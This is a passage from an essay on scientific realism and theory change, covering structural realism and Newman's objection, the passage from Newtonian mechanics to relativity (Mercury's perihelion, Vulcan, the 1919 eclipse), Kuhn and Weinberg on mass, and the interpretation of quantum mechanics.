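One objection, which Stemeroff (2022) takes from Psillos, is that equations might survive only because physicists keep the useful ones, whether or not they describe anything deep. This seems weak here, since Lorentz did not copy Fresnel's laws into Maxwell's theory but derived them from its account of fields. An antirealist like van Fraassen has a better reply, which is that the agreement between Fresnel's and Maxwell's theories may show only that both fit what people can observe. Anyone with a lamp and a light meter can check that glass reflects 4 per cent of the light, so any acceptable successor had to agree with Fresnel about that.

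### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman raised the most serious difficulty in 1928, long before Worrall's paper. He was responding to Bertrand Russell, who had held that science reveals only the structure of the physical world. Someone might claim only that three unobservable things stand in some relation that puts them in order. In logic, a relation is just a list of pairs, and the list cup–shoe, shoe–Moon and cup–Moon puts a cup, a shoe and the Moon in order. These objects therefore have the claimed structure, and so do any other three. The person has claimed only that at least three things exist.

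William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman applied this to whole theories in 1985. To state only the structure of Maxwell's theory, one replaces "electric field" and similar terms with "something". The result is the claim that some things stand in these relations to each other and to what we observe. This claim is automatically true if the theory is consistent, everything it implies about observations is true, and the world contains enough objects. Structural realism would then require no more belief than van Fraassen's antirealism does.

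Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi replied that the relations should be natural or causal, which excludes arbitrary lists such as the one with the shoe. Demopoulos objected that theories also make significant claims about relations that are not natural in this sense. Worrall and Elie Zahar accepted that the stripped-down statement has only empirical content but held that this was enough for a kind of realism. James Ladyman avoided the problem by denying that a relation is a list. He took structure to include facts about what would happen in other circumstances.

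Melia and Saatsi's reply fits Fresnel's case well, since physicists do treat the amplitude of a light wave as a cause, and doubling it makes the light heat a surface four times as fast. But anyone who accepts this already believes more than the equations. It would be odd to stop there, because physicists also kept Fresnel's claims that light vibrates across its direction of travel and that overlapping waves add together. Selective realists would count these claims among the parts of his theory that produced its success, and the ether does not seem to have been one of those parts. When Fresnel wrote his prize essay, he still pictured the ether as a fluid whose vibrations run along the ray. He later gave up both ideas, and the prediction of the bright spot was unaffected.

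Psillos argues that Fresnel's word "ether" referred to the electromagnetic field all along. The two are similar in that both fill all space and carry light. Worrall thinks the question of reference is beside the point, and he seems right, because calling the field "ether" would not restore the rigid solid or the state of rest that physicists gave up.

### Whether exact survival is typical

Worrall admitted that his example was unusual. Fresnel's equations for reflection passed into Maxwell's theory unchanged, whereas old equations more often survive only as limiting cases of new ones. Fresnel's formula for the speed of light in moving water follows the more common pattern. In relativity, it is an approximation that holds only when the water moves slowly compared with light. It also needs a small correction because different colours travel through water at different speeds. Even the reflection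 equations are exact only within Maxwell's theory, which is now a limiting case of a quantum theory of light.

A theory's structure can also survive its replacement when the theory has no equations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that chemists who believed in phlogiston already classed burning, breathing and the rusting of metals as one kind of process, and the smelting of ore as its reverse. Lavoisier's oxygen theory kept this classification. Judging how much of a theory survives is harder in a case like this than in physics.

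If equations usually survive only approximately, structural realists need a notion of approximate truth, which Laudan said no realist had defined. They are better placed to answer him than other realists, because they can calculate how far an old formula departs from a new one. There is no comparable way to measure how close a rigid solid is to an electromagnetic field. For water flowing at 7 metres per second, about the speed in Fizeau's experiment, Fresnel's formula gives a drag that differs from the relativistic value by about two parts in a hundred million, ignoring the correction for colour.

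## From Newtonian to relativistic mechanics

Newtonian mechanics is the best-known example of a theory that survives as a limiting case of its successor. Physicists relied on it for more than two centuries, and it had far more successes than caloric or the ether. In his *Principia* of 1687 Newton set out three laws of motion. A body moves in a straight line at a steady speed unless a force acts on it. A force F gives a body of mass m an acceleration a such that F = ma. If one body pushes or pulls another, the second pushes or pulls the first just as hard in the opposite direction. He added a law of gravity, by which two bodies of masses M and m, a distance r apart, attract each other with a force

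F = GMm/r²,

where G is a constant of nature. The laws came with a picture of the world. Newton held that a single time passes equally everywhere, and his law makes the Sun pull on a planet across empty space without delay.

Newton's law did not match observations perfectly at first. The Moon's orbit is an oval that slowly turns, and for about sixty years mathematicians could derive only half the observed rate of turning from the law. Some proposed changing the law, but in 1750 the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut showed that the mistake was in the mathematics, as Thomas Kuhn recounts in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962).

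The planet Uranus, which William Herschel discovered in 1781, also strayed from its calculated path. *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (Berche and Medina, 2024) quotes the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier complaining that the proposed explanations had no calculations to support them. These included the resistance of the ether, a large satellite, an unknown planet, and even a law of gravity that became less exact far from the Sun. Le Verrier calculated where an unknown planet would have to be. In September 1846 Johann Galle and Heinrich d'Arrest, observing from Berlin, confirmed this novel prediction when they found Neptune within one degree of the calculated position.

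### Corrections for speed

Physicists call the theory in Einstein's 1905 paper special relativity. Its formulas differ from Newton's by a factor that depends on a body's speed v and the speed of light c:

γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²).

A clock moving at speed v runs slow by this factor, and a body's momentum is γmv where Newton had mv. When v is much smaller than c, one can write the factor as a series:

γ = 1 + v²/2c² + 3v⁴/8c⁴ + …

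The Earth travels round the Sun at 30 kilometres per second, so v²/c² is 1 in 100 million, the size of the effect that Michelson and Morley tried to detect. The third term is far too small to matter, so Newton's formula for the Earth's momentum is wrong by about the size of the second term, 5 parts in a billion. A clock moving at this speed loses about a sixth of a second in a year.

The series also recovers Newton's formula for the energy of motion. Einstein's expression is (γ − 1)mc², which becomes

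(γ − 1)mc² = ½mv² + 3mv⁴/8c² + …

The first term is Newton's, and the second gives the approximate size of his error at any moderate speed.

At nine-tenths of the speed of light, γ is about 2.3, and Newton's formula gives less than half the true momentum. Some electrons from radium move that fast, and the German physicist Walter Kaufmann measured how electric and magnetic fields deflect them. In 1906 he reported results that contradicted Einstein's formula. Anyone who insisted on dropping a theory as soon as a measurement contradicted it would have dropped special relativity within about a year. Einstein did not withdraw the theory, and later measurements agreed with him. In *Physics and History*, the physicist Steven Weinberg cites Kaufmann as someone time has shown to be wrong, since fast electrons obeyed the laws of relativity even before anyone knew those laws.

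### Newton's law from curved space-time

Newton's gravity did not fit into special relativity. In Newton's theory, the Sun pulls on a planet without delay, which requires all observers to agree on which distant events happen at the same time. In special relativity, observers in relative motion disagree about this. Einstein's general relativity, completed in 1915, replaced the force with the curvature of space and time. A mass bends the space and time around it, and a falling body follows the straightest available path.

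To see how Newton's law follows from this, imagine a falling body that carries a clock. For every second that passes on a clock at rest far away, the falling clock records about

1 − v²/2c² − GM/rc²

seconds. The first correction is the one for speed. The second is there because clocks run slower near a mass. The straightest path between two nearby events is the one on which the falling clock records the most time. If we multiply both corrections by mc², this condition requires that ½mv² + GMm/r, added up over the journey, be as small as possible. Mathematicians had known since the 1830s that this is another way of writing F = ma with Newton's force of gravity. A ball thrown upwards gains time by climbing to where clocks run faster, and loses time by moving quickly. Its familiar arc is the best compromise between the two.

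The derivation works when v²/c² and GM/rc² are both small. For a planet in a circular orbit, the two quantities are equal. Ni (2005), in *Empirical Foundations of the Relativistic Gravity*, puts GM/rc² at 1 in 100 million at the Earth's distance from the Sun and about 2 in a million at the Sun's surface.

The Sun curves space as well as time, by a similar fraction. But a slow body doesn't travel far in a given time, so the curvature of space affects its motion only at the next level of precision. Einstein told his friend Michele Besso in December 1915 that this is the only reason Newton's theory is so simple (Janssen and Renn 2021, *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*).

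### Mercury's orbit

Astronomers first encountered that next level of precision with Mercury. If the Sun's inverse-square pull were the only force on a planet, the planet would retrace the same ellipse for ever. But Mercury's ellipse slowly turns, so its perihelion (the point nearest the Sun) moves forward a little on each orbit. Berche and Medina break down the turning as follows, in arcseconds (3,600 to a degree).

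| Contribution | Arcseconds per century |
|---|---|
| Turning as seen from the Earth | 5,599.7 |
| Slow wobble of the Earth's own axis | −5,025.6 |
| Pull of Venus | −277.9 |
| Pull of Jupiter | −153.6 |
| Pull of the Earth | −90.0 |
| Pull of the other planets and slight flattening of the Sun | −10.0 |
| Left over | 42.6 |

The planets account for about 531 arcseconds, and the remainder is uncertain by about 1 arcsecond. The remainder is so small that it alone would take three million years to carry the perihelion once round the Sun.

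General relativity predicts an extra turning on each orbit of

6πGM/(ac²(1 − e²)) radians,

where M is the mass of the Sun, a is half the length of the ellipse and e measures how stretched it is. For the Sun, GM/c² is 1.477 kilometres. For Mercury, a is 57.91 million kilometres and e is 0.2056, so 1 − e² is 0.9577. The result is

6π × 1.477 ÷ (57,910,000 × 0.9577) ≈ 5.02 × 10⁻⁷ radians,

or 0.1035 arcseconds. Mercury takes 88 days to go round the Sun and so completes about 415 orbits in a century:

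0.1035 × 415 ≈ 43 arcseconds.

Astronomers had measured every quantity in the formula for other purposes, so Einstein had nothing to adjust.

### Fifty-six years with Vulcan

In 1840 François Arago suggested that Le Verrier study Mercury's motion. Le Verrier's first theory did not agree well with observations of Mercury crossing the Sun in 1848. As Ni recounts, Le Verrier wrote that he could not tell whether to blame errors in the analysis or gaps in what astronomers knew about the heavens. He had settled the question by 1859, after recalculating the pull of every planet and comparing the results with 397 observations from Paris and 14 crossings of the Sun. Mercury's perihelion was moving 38 arcseconds a century faster than the theory predicted. Adding those 38 arcseconds made the fit so good that he could no longer doubt them (Laskar, 2017, *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte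 de Neptune*). In 1882 the American astronomer Simon Newcomb raised the figure to 43.

Le Verrier explained the discrepancy as he had explained that of Uranus, by suggesting an unknown planet, this time inside Mercury's orbit. A doctor named Lescarbault then reported seeing a planet cross the Sun. Le Verrier questioned him, examined his instruments and vouched for him before the Academy of Sciences in January 1860. Le Verrier called the planet Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it for more than half a century, especially during eclipses, and Le Verrier still believed it existed when he died in 1877, according to MacTutor, a history of mathematics site.

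Vulcan could not have caused the anomalous shift in Mercury's perihelion. *Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion* (2022) calculates that a planet with a seventeenth of Mercury's mass would have had too small an effect on any realistic orbit. A planet that could explain the whole discrepancy would need 1.6 times Mercury's mass, and people might have noticed it in antiquity.

Others tried changing the law of gravity. The American astronomer Asaph Hall calculated that Mercury's motion could be explained if gravity weakened as 1/r^2.00000016 instead of 1/r². A small excess δ in the exponent rotates an orbit by about πδ radians per revolution, and π × 0.00000016 is 5.03 × 10⁻⁷, almost exactly what Einstein later found for Mercury. But Hall had chosen his exponent to fit Mercury, and Berche and Medina note that it spoiled the results for the other planets. Hall's law rotates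 every planet's orbit by the same angle per revolution, whereas in Einstein's formula the angle decreases as the orbit gets larger.

It was probably reasonable to keep using Newton's theory for the 56 years between Le Verrier's paper and Einstein's. In 1859, the problem with Mercury's orbit looked much like three earlier ones. The Moon's orbit had turned twice as fast as predicted, sound had travelled faster than Newton calculated, and Uranus had departed from its expected path. Scientists had solved all three without changing Newton's laws, and Le Verrier had solved one of them himself. There was also no better theory. Kuhn thought that scientists never abandon an established theory until they have another to replace it. That seems sensible here, because astronomers who gave up Newton's theory over 43 arcseconds would have had no way to calculate the other 531.

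It was less reasonable to be sure that unseen matter would turn up, particularly after decades of failed searches, and not everyone was. Kuhn wrote that no one seriously questioned Newton's theory because of Mercury, but Newcomb had speculated in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* that the inverse-square law might be only approximate, as Weinberg pointed out in *The New York Review of Books* in 1999. Hall's attempt is also evidence against Kuhn's claim.

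The long record of success was also weaker evidence than it looked. Ni estimates that observations tested Newton's law of gravity to between 1 part in 1,000 and 1 part in 10,000 in Newton's time, and to about 1 part in 100 million by 1859. Relativistic corrections to the law are of order GM/rc², which is about 2.5 parts in 100 million at Mercury's distance from the Sun. So Newton's law passed its tests while they were too coarse to detect its difference from Einstein's, and failed almost as soon as they were precise enough.

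### Einstein's first answer and the eclipse of 1919

Einstein also put up with a wrong answer for Mercury. In June 1913 he and Besso calculated the motion of its perihelion from an early version of general relativity. The theory gave 18 arcseconds a century, about 25 too few. They looked for other effects that might make up the difference, but the effect of the Sun's rotation, for example, was much too small and had the wrong sign. Einstein kept quiet about the result and kept working on the theory for another two years. Janssen and Renn consider this perfectly rational, because a theory that explains less than half of a small discrepancy is disappointing but not refuted.

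In November 1915 the final theory gave 43 arcseconds a century for Mercury, against a discrepancy that astronomers then put at 45, give or take 5. Whether this counts as a novel prediction depends on how strictly one reads the definition. Astronomers knew the number in advance, and Einstein listed the failure over Mercury among his reasons for giving up the earlier theory. But he did not build the new equations to produce 43, and they contain no constant that he could have tuned to get it. So it seems fair to count it, as with Laplace's calculation of the speed of sound. The evidence from other planets was poor at the time. Astronomers assigned the Earth and Mars unexplained motions of 11 and 9 arcseconds a century, and Einstein's formula gave about 4 and 1. He attributed the mismatch to the difficulty of locating the perihelion of a nearly circular orbit, and conceded that only Mercury really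 demonstrated the effect.

The bending of starlight by the Sun was a prediction of something that no one had yet measured. Light does not move slowly, so the curvature of space affects it as much as the slowing of clocks does. For a ray that grazes the Sun, Newton's theory (if light consists of particles) gives a deflection of 2GM/Rc², where R is the Sun's radius. General relativity gives twice as much:

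4GM/Rc² = 4 × 1.477 ÷ 696,000 ≈ 8.5 × 10⁻⁶ radians ≈ 1.75 arcseconds.

Newton's theory predicts only half the actual deflection of starlight by the Sun. The Sun's gravitational field is weak, but the Newtonian limit also requires speeds much lower than that of light. Einstein predicted the same smaller value in 1911, before his theory included the curvature of space. War and bad weather kept astronomers from making the measurements that would have contradicted him.

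In 1919 Arthur Eddington and other British astronomers photographed stars near the Sun during a total eclipse and reported a deflection close to Einstein's prediction of 1.75 arcseconds, rather than the Newtonian 0.87. The result made Einstein famous, but it was imprecise. Ni puts the accuracy of all such eclipse measurements before 1960 at no better than 10 to 20 per cent. *Shadow in the Galactic Center* (2025) notes that the astronomer Erwin Freundlich later got an average of about 2.2 arcseconds. Einstein's assistant Peter Bergmann still regarded the numerical agreement as questionable in 1942. The measurements were enough to prefer Einstein's value to Newton's, but they did not establish that general relativity was exactly right.

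### Whether "mass" changed its meaning

Kuhn denied that Newton's theory is a special case of Einstein's. He accepted that if we assume v²/c² is very small, the laws of relativity let us derive statements that look just like Newton's laws. But he called the derivation "spurious" because its symbols still stand for Einstein's quantities. Mass, for example, is conserved in Newton's physics but can turn into energy in Einstein's. To get Newton's laws we would also have to change what the symbols mean, and then we would no longer be deriving them from relativity. Kuhn thought the argument explained why Newton's laws had worked and why a driver can safely rely on them, but he compared it to the argument for teaching surveyors Earth-centred astronomy.

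He also replied to people who say that Newton's theory, properly confined to slow bodies, was never refuted. He argued that one could save the phlogiston theory the same way, by confining it to the reactions it explained well, and that scientists who trusted a theory only where someone had already tested it could never use it to explore anything new.

Weinberg replied in The New York Review of Books in 1998. He granted that physicists disagreed about the meaning of mass in the early years of relativity, and that some spoke of different masses for forces along and across a body's motion. But he argued that this confusion is over, and that physicists today usually mean *rest mass*, which does not depend on a body's speed and is much like what people meant by mass before Einstein. Physicists can also still think in the old way, because they learn Newtonian mechanics first and use it throughout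 their careers.

This answers only part of the objection. Heating a block of gold increases its rest mass, because the energy it absorbs has mass, whereas its Newtonian mass would stay the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Equivalence of Mass and Energy* uses this example to show how the two theories differ. For a kilogram of gold heated by 100 degrees, the increase is about 0.14 billionths of a gram. Kuhn is right that no property of the gold is exactly what Newton meant by mass, but the prediction requires only a quantity that people can measure in the same way and that stays constant to within a known error. Kuhn himself accepted that the two masses can be measured in the same way at low speeds.

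The comparison with phlogiston seems weaker. One can calculate from relativity where Newton's laws hold and how wrong they are elsewhere. No one can use the chemistry of oxygen to derive an amount of phlogiston that is nearly right under some condition. Kuhn's point about exploring new cases is better. To predict Neptune, Le Verrier had to apply Newton's law further from the Sun than anyone had tested it. Astronomers did claim that the law held everywhere, and they needed that claim to explore new cases.

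### What is permanent in a theory

Weinberg distinguished a "hard" part of a physical theory from a "soft" part. The hard part is the equations, together with an understanding of how to measure the quantities in them and which phenomena they apply to. The soft part is the picture of reality that physicists use to explain to themselves why the equations work. He argued that the soft part changes, but the hard part of a mature theory is a permanent achievement, and its growing range and accuracy bring science closer to the truth.

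In a letter to the same magazine, the philosopher Alex Levine objected that Newton's followers did not present their laws as approximations, so strictly speaking the laws are false. Navigators still calculate as if the stars sat on a sphere turning around the Earth, though hardly any of them believe they do.

Weinberg answered that a statement about an approximation can be exactly true. His example was Maxwell's equations, whose errors become as small as one likes when the fields are weak enough and vary slowly enough. The error in Newton's formula for momentum likewise shrinks towards zero as v/c does. This is a good defence of the equations, but Levine's example of the navigators is still a fair warning against taking a picture to be true because calculations based on it come out right.

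Newton's equations still work within limits, but physicists have abandoned parts of his picture of the world, including absolute time. Clocks on GPS satellites gain about 38 millionths of a second a day on clocks on the ground, because the effect of their altitude outweighs the effect of their speed. The difference is small enough that Newton's assumption works well for most purposes. But he also held that there is always a fact, the same for every observer, about whether two distant events happen at the same time. Physicists now think there is no such fact, and it would be odd to call his claim nearly true because observers usually disagree only slightly.

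The other is force at a distance. In general relativity nothing pulls on a falling apple, and a change in the Sun's gravity would take about eight minutes to reach us. Newton may not have been deeply committed to this part of his theory. Weinberg reads Newton's slogan *Hypotheses non fingo* ("I do not make hypotheses") as a sign that he vouched for the predictions but not for the reality of a force acting at a distance. The predictions could not have established such a force, because they can be derived without it. In the 1920s the French mathematician Élie Cartan rewrote Newton's theory with curved space-time in place of the gravitational force, and his version makes the same predictions.

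Selective realists can cope with these losses as they did with caloric. Le Verrier's calculation for Neptune used a single time and a force that acts without delay, but it would have worked just as well with the weaker, true assumption that planets accelerate as if both existed, to within about 1 part in 100 million. But no one in 1846 could have stated that assumption, because no one knew that the speed of light had anything to do with gravity. Weinberg counts the range over which a theory's equations hold as part of what lasts, but he also accepts that physicists' understanding of that range changes with the picture. Physicists learned the correct range for Newton's laws from the theory that replaced them.

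### Current tests of general relativity

Physicists have now tested general relativity far more precisely than Eddington could. In 2003 they measured the delay of radio signals passing near the Sun on their way to and from the Cassini spacecraft. According to Ni, the measured curvature of space by the Sun was 1.000021 ± 0.000023 times the predicted value. General relativity also requires all materials to fall at the same rate, which Newton had checked with pendulums to about 1 part in 1,000. *Fundamental Physics in 2025* (2025) reports that the MICROSCOPE satellite experiment found no difference between titanium and platinum to about 1 part in 10¹⁵. It also reports that laboratory experiments have found no departure from the inverse-square law down to about a twentieth of a millimetre.

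Pairs of neutron stars, the extremely dense remains of exploded stars, allow a different kind of test. As they orbit each other, they should lose energy by sending out gravitational waves and move closer together. *The double neutron star PSR J1946+2052* (2025) reports that the orbital period of one pair is shrinking by about 58 millionths of a second a year. The measured rate is 1.00005 times the predicted one, with an uncertainty of 0.00091. This result is about twice as precise as the same test on the first such pair discovered, but the test on another pair, the Double Pulsar, is roughly ten times more precise still.

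None of these tests has turned up a discrepancy like Mercury's, and some physicists would welcome one. The *Ad Astra White Paper* (2026), which proposes future work for NASA, calls finding a quantum theory of gravity one of the deepest open problems in physics and argues that a measured deviation from general relativity would provide a path towards such a theory. Many physicists already regard general relativity as an approximation that works only at large enough distances. By contrast, most astronomers in 1880 knew that Newton's theory did not match Mercury's orbit but expected to explain the discrepancy without replacing the theory.

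## Quantum mechanics and the dispute over its interpretation

Physicists developed quantum mechanics between 1900 and 1927, and it changed how they describe atoms, electrons and light. It replaced *classical physics*, the combination of Newton's mechanics and Maxwell's theory of light and electricity. Quantum mechanics has passed every experimental test so far, but physicists still disagree about what its equations describe.

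### Heat, atoms and spectral lines

Classical physics gave the wrong answer for the glow of a hot oven. It assigned every light wave that fits inside the oven the same average energy, kT, where T is the temperature and k is a constant. There is no limit to how short the waves can be, so the oven would contain infinite energy, nearly all of it at very short wavelengths. In 1900 the German physicist Max Planck found a formula that fitted the measurements. He assumed that matter exchanges energy with light of frequency f only in lumps of size hf, where h is a new constant of nature. The average energy of a wave is then

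hf / (e^(hf/kT) − 1).

At 5,800 kelvin, roughly the temperature of the Sun's surface, this gives 99 per cent of the classical value for an infrared wave a tenth of a millimetre long, but less than a billionth of it for an ultraviolet wave a thousand times shorter. Classical physics had worked for long waves because their lumps of energy are tiny compared with kT.

Atoms were a worse problem. In 1911 Ernest Rutherford concluded that an atom has a small, heavy nucleus with electrons around it. In Maxwell's theory a circling electron gives off light and loses energy, so the electron in a hydrogen atom should spiral into the nucleus within about 16 trillionths of a second. Its light should also change colour smoothly on the way in, but hydrogen gives off light only at certain wavelengths, called spectral lines. In 1885 the Swiss schoolteacher Johann Balmer had found a formula for the visible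 ones:

1/λ = R(1/2² − 1/n²), with n = 3, 4, 5 and so on,

where λ is the wavelength and R is a number now called the Rydberg constant. Nobody knew why it worked.

In 1913 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr proposed that an electron can occupy only certain orbits, and that it emits no light while it stays in one. When it drops to a lower orbit, it loses an energy hf and emits light of frequency f. Bohr had no mechanism for any of this, but as *Rutherford, Radioactivity, and the Atomic Nucleus* (2012) explains, he could calculate R from the mass and charge of the electron, the speed of light and Planck's constant.

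### Bohr's helium result

Bohr's theory soon had a more striking success. The astronomer Edward Pickering had found lines in the star ζ Puppis that fitted Balmer's formula if n could also be a half-number such as 3.5, so people took them for hydrogen lines. Bohr attributed them to helium atoms that had lost one of their two electrons. The helium nucleus has twice the charge of hydrogen's, which multiplies R by four, and

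4R(1/4² − 1/n²) = R(1/2² − 1/(n/2)²),

which is Balmer's formula with half-numbers allowed. A physicist in Rutherford's laboratory, Evan Evans, then found the lines in pure helium, according to *Early Atomic Models* (2012).

The spectroscopist Alfred Fowler objected that the numbers were slightly off. As *The Spectrum of He+ as a Proving Ground for Bohr's Model* (2024) recounts, Bohr's formula made the constant for ionised helium exactly 4 times that for hydrogen, but Fowler's measurements gave about 4.0016. Bohr replied that he had treated the nucleus as fixed. In fact the electron and the nucleus both circle their common centre of mass, which has the same effect as making the electron slightly lighter. A hydrogen nucleus is 1,836.15 times as heavy as an electron and a helium nucleus 7,294.3 times, so the corrected ratio is

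4 × (1 + 1/1,836.15) ÷ (1 + 1/7,294.3) = 4.00163.

Fowler conceded, and in 1914 he used Bohr's formula to calculate the mass of the hydrogen nucleus as 1,836 electron masses, give or take 12 (*The many faces of the Bohr atom* (2013)). When Einstein heard of the helium result, he said that "the theory of Bohr must then be right".

Electrons do not travel in orbits of the kind Bohr described. Physicists found this out partly from ordinary helium, which has two electrons. *Blurred orbits and blurred particles* (2025) describes how they struggled to calculate the energy needed to remove one electron, even with methods that astronomers had developed for planets. Heisenberg solved the problem in 1926 with the new quantum mechanics.

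Bohr's success looks like a serious counterexample to realism, because he predicted a number to six figures from a false picture. But the ratio depends on very little of the picture. Suppose only that the energies of a one-electron atom depend on the electron's corrected mass μ, Planck's constant h and the strength of the electrical attraction, which is proportional to Ze², where Z is the nuclear charge and e is the electron's charge. The only way to combine these into an energy is

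a number × μZ²e⁴/h².

Helium has Z = 2, so any theory of this kind, including quantum mechanics, gives 4 times the ratio of the corrected masses, or 4.00163, whether or not it includes orbits. By the test Vickers proposed for caloric, the helium ratio was no reason to believe in orbits, because a weaker and true assumption would have been enough to derive it.

Arnold Sommerfeld's later success is harder to explain. In 1916 he used elliptical orbits and special relativity to calculate small splittings in the lines of hydrogen, and his formula was the same one that Paul Dirac's quantum theory gave in 1928. Realists usually defend Bohr by noting that he borrowed Balmer's formula, which merely summarises measurements. Vickers (2019), in *Disarming the Ultimate Historical Challenge to Scientific Realism*, points out that this defence does not work for Sommerfeld, but thinks a realist can still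 account for his result. A common explanation is that Sommerfeld left out both the electron's wave behaviour and its spin, and that the two errors cancel. If so, he was lucky, and realists can accept that only if such luck is rare.

### A thrown ball

Physicists quickly abandoned the old theory of orbits once they had a better one. In 1925 Werner Heisenberg dropped the orbits and calculated with tables of numbers tied to the light that atoms give off. In 1926 Erwin Schrödinger used Louis de Broglie's idea that every moving particle has a wavelength h/mv, and wrote an equation for the wave, or *wavefunction*. The two theories looked very different but made the same predictions. Max Born proposed that the square of the wave's height at a place gives the probability of finding the particle there. By 1927 experimenters had seen electrons diffract like light, and Heisenberg had argued that a particle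 cannot have both a sharp position and a sharp momentum.

De Broglie's formula shows why classical mechanics still works for large objects. A ball of 0.15 kilograms thrown at 30 metres per second has a wavelength of

6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ ÷ (0.15 × 30) ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻³⁴ metres.

A thrown ball has a wavelength of about 10⁻³⁴ metres, about ten billion billion times smaller than a proton. If the ball flies through a window a metre wide, diffraction spreads its direction by about 10⁻³⁴ radians, which no one could ever measure. An electron in a hydrogen atom has a wavelength of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, three times the width of the atom, so it cannot follow anything like a classical path there.

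Classical mechanics is therefore limited in the same way as Newton's gravity. But it matches the newer theory less closely, because quantum mechanics also allows states in which a ball is in two places at once, however short its wavelength. Air molecules and light that bounce off the ball make any interference between the two positions practically impossible to detect, an effect called *decoherence*. Decoherence does not explain, however, why people always find the ball in one place.

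Physicists gave up the classical claim that matter and light can exchange energy in any amount. Most also gave up the claims that a particle always has an exact position and velocity, and that the present state of the world fixes its future, though some interpretations of quantum mechanics keep one or both. John Bell showed in the 1960s, and experiments have since confirmed, that particles cannot both have all their properties before anyone measures them and be influenced only by their immediate surroundings. There is still no agreement on which of the two claims to give up. *Scientific Realism meets Metaphysics of Quantum Mechanics* (Saatsi, 2017) quotes Peter Lewis's summary that "not everything in our received classical worldview can be right".

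### The measurement problem

The dispute begins with what happens in a measurement. A detector always finds an electron's spin either up or down. Before the measurement, the electron can be in a *superposition*, a combination of both, with a weight of, say, 0.6 for up and 0.8 for down. Suppose the detector's pointer swings left for an electron that is up and right for one that is down. Schrödinger's equation acts on each part of a superposition separately, so for this electron it gives a pointer that is also in a superposition, with a weight of 0.6 for left and 0.8 for right. But observers only ever see the pointer swing one way or the other, left in 36 per cent of trials and right in 64 per cent, which are the squares of the weights.

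Textbooks deal with this by adding a rule that a measurement makes the wavefunction *collapse* to one result. But a detector is made of atoms, and the rule does not specify which interactions between atoms count as measurements.

The *Copenhagen interpretation*, which grew out of the views of Bohr and Heisenberg, keeps the rule. It treats the experimenter and the apparatus as part of a classical world separate from the quantum system. In this view, the system has no definite properties until someone measures them. Related *information-based* views treat the wavefunction as a record of what someone knows or expects, so collapse is just that person learning something.

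*Pilot-wave theory*, which de Broglie presented in 1927 and the American physicist David Bohm revived in 1952, adds particles that always have exact positions and follow definite paths guided by the wave. The pointer is in one place because its particles are. However, a particle's motion can depend instantly on what happens to another particle far away, which is hard to reconcile with relativity.

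In 1957 the American physicist Hugh Everett proposed keeping Schrödinger's equation and dropping collapse. On this *many-worlds* view, both results happen. The world branches, and in each branch a copy of the observer sees one result.

*Physical collapse* theories change the Schrödinger equation so that wavefunctions collapse by themselves. In the best-known version, from the 1980s, a single particle's wavefunction collapses about once in 300 million years. A gram of matter contains about 6 × 10²³ protons and neutrons, so about 60 million collapses occur in it every second, and a single collapse is enough to give a pointer a definite position. No experiment has yet found such a collapse.

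### What physicists think

In 2025 the journal *Nature* emailed a survey to more than 15,000 researchers who had recently published on quantum mechanics, and also invited people at a meeting for the theory's centenary to take part. Gibney (2025), in *What Does Quantum Mechanics Say About Reality?*, reports the answers of the 1,101 who replied.

| Preferred interpretation | Share |
|---|---|
| Copenhagen | 36% |
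| Information-based | 17% |
| Many worlds | 15% |
| Pilot wave | 7% |
| Physical collapse | 4% |
| Relational (quantum states describe only relations between systems) | 4% |
| Other answers, including none | 17% |

Fewer than one in ten of those invited took part, and people who care about the subject were probably more likely to reply, so the shares are only a rough guide. *Nature* also corrected the many-worlds category, which it had wrongly combined with another view called consistent histories.

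Only 24 per cent thought their preferred interpretation was correct, while the rest considered it adequate or merely useful. Nearly half of the experimenters chose Copenhagen, but only 20 per cent of those who had done research on the foundations of quantum theory or on philosophy did. Among Copenhagen's supporters, 29 per cent take the wavefunction to be real and 63 per cent take it to be information about probabilities. Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* adds that when *Nature* asked whether an unobserved electron passes through both slits, 31 per cent said yes, 14 per cent said no and 48 per cent called the question meaningless.

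### Von Neumann's proof

Some critics think that physicists settled on Copenhagen for bad reasons and then stayed with it. Their best historical evidence is the fate of the pilot wave theory, which de Broglie gave up after it met objections at a conference in 1927. Five years later the mathematician John von Neumann published a proof that many physicists took to rule out all theories with *hidden variables*, facts that the wavefunction leaves out and that would fix the result of every measurement. De Broglie's theory was of this type.

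The proof assumes that the average of a sum of two quantities equals the sum of their averages, even when the two can't be measured together. For example, measuring an electron's spin in either of two perpendicular directions gives +1 or −1 in suitable units. In quantum mechanics the sum of these two quantities is √2 times the spin along the diagonal between them, so measuring the sum gives +√2 or −√2. If hidden variables fix all three results for one electron, each average is the result itself, and the assumption requires two numbers that are each +1 or −1 to add up to √2 or −√2. They can only add up to −2, 0 or 2, so under this assumption there can be no hidden variables.

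The flaw is that quantum mechanics requires the rule only for averages over many electrons. If a batch of electrons all have spin +1 along the diagonal, measurements in each of the two directions average about 0.707. These averages add up to 1.414, or √2, even though no two individual results do. Hidden variables would have to reproduce the averages, but the rule need not hold for each electron.

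The German philosopher Grete Hermann made this objection to von Neumann's proof in 1935. According to *Grete Hermann* (2008), physicists almost entirely ignored her for nearly 30 years and went on citing the proof. Bell made the same objection independently in 1966. *John Bell and the Nature of the Quantum World* (2014) attributes the proof's wide acceptance to von Neumann's high reputation.

Dieks (2018), in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*, thinks this story is unfair. He argues that von Neumann showed only that a hidden-variable theory must depart from the mathematical structure of quantum mechanics, and never claimed that such theories were impossible. Bohm's theory does depart from it, since measuring a particle's momentum in that theory does not generally reveal the momentum it already had. Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, side with Hermann and Bell. They quote von Neumann's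 conclusion that, for any non-statistical account to be possible, "the present system of quantum mechanics would have to be objectively false". The dispute continues, with *Hidden Variables* (2024) siding with von Neumann.

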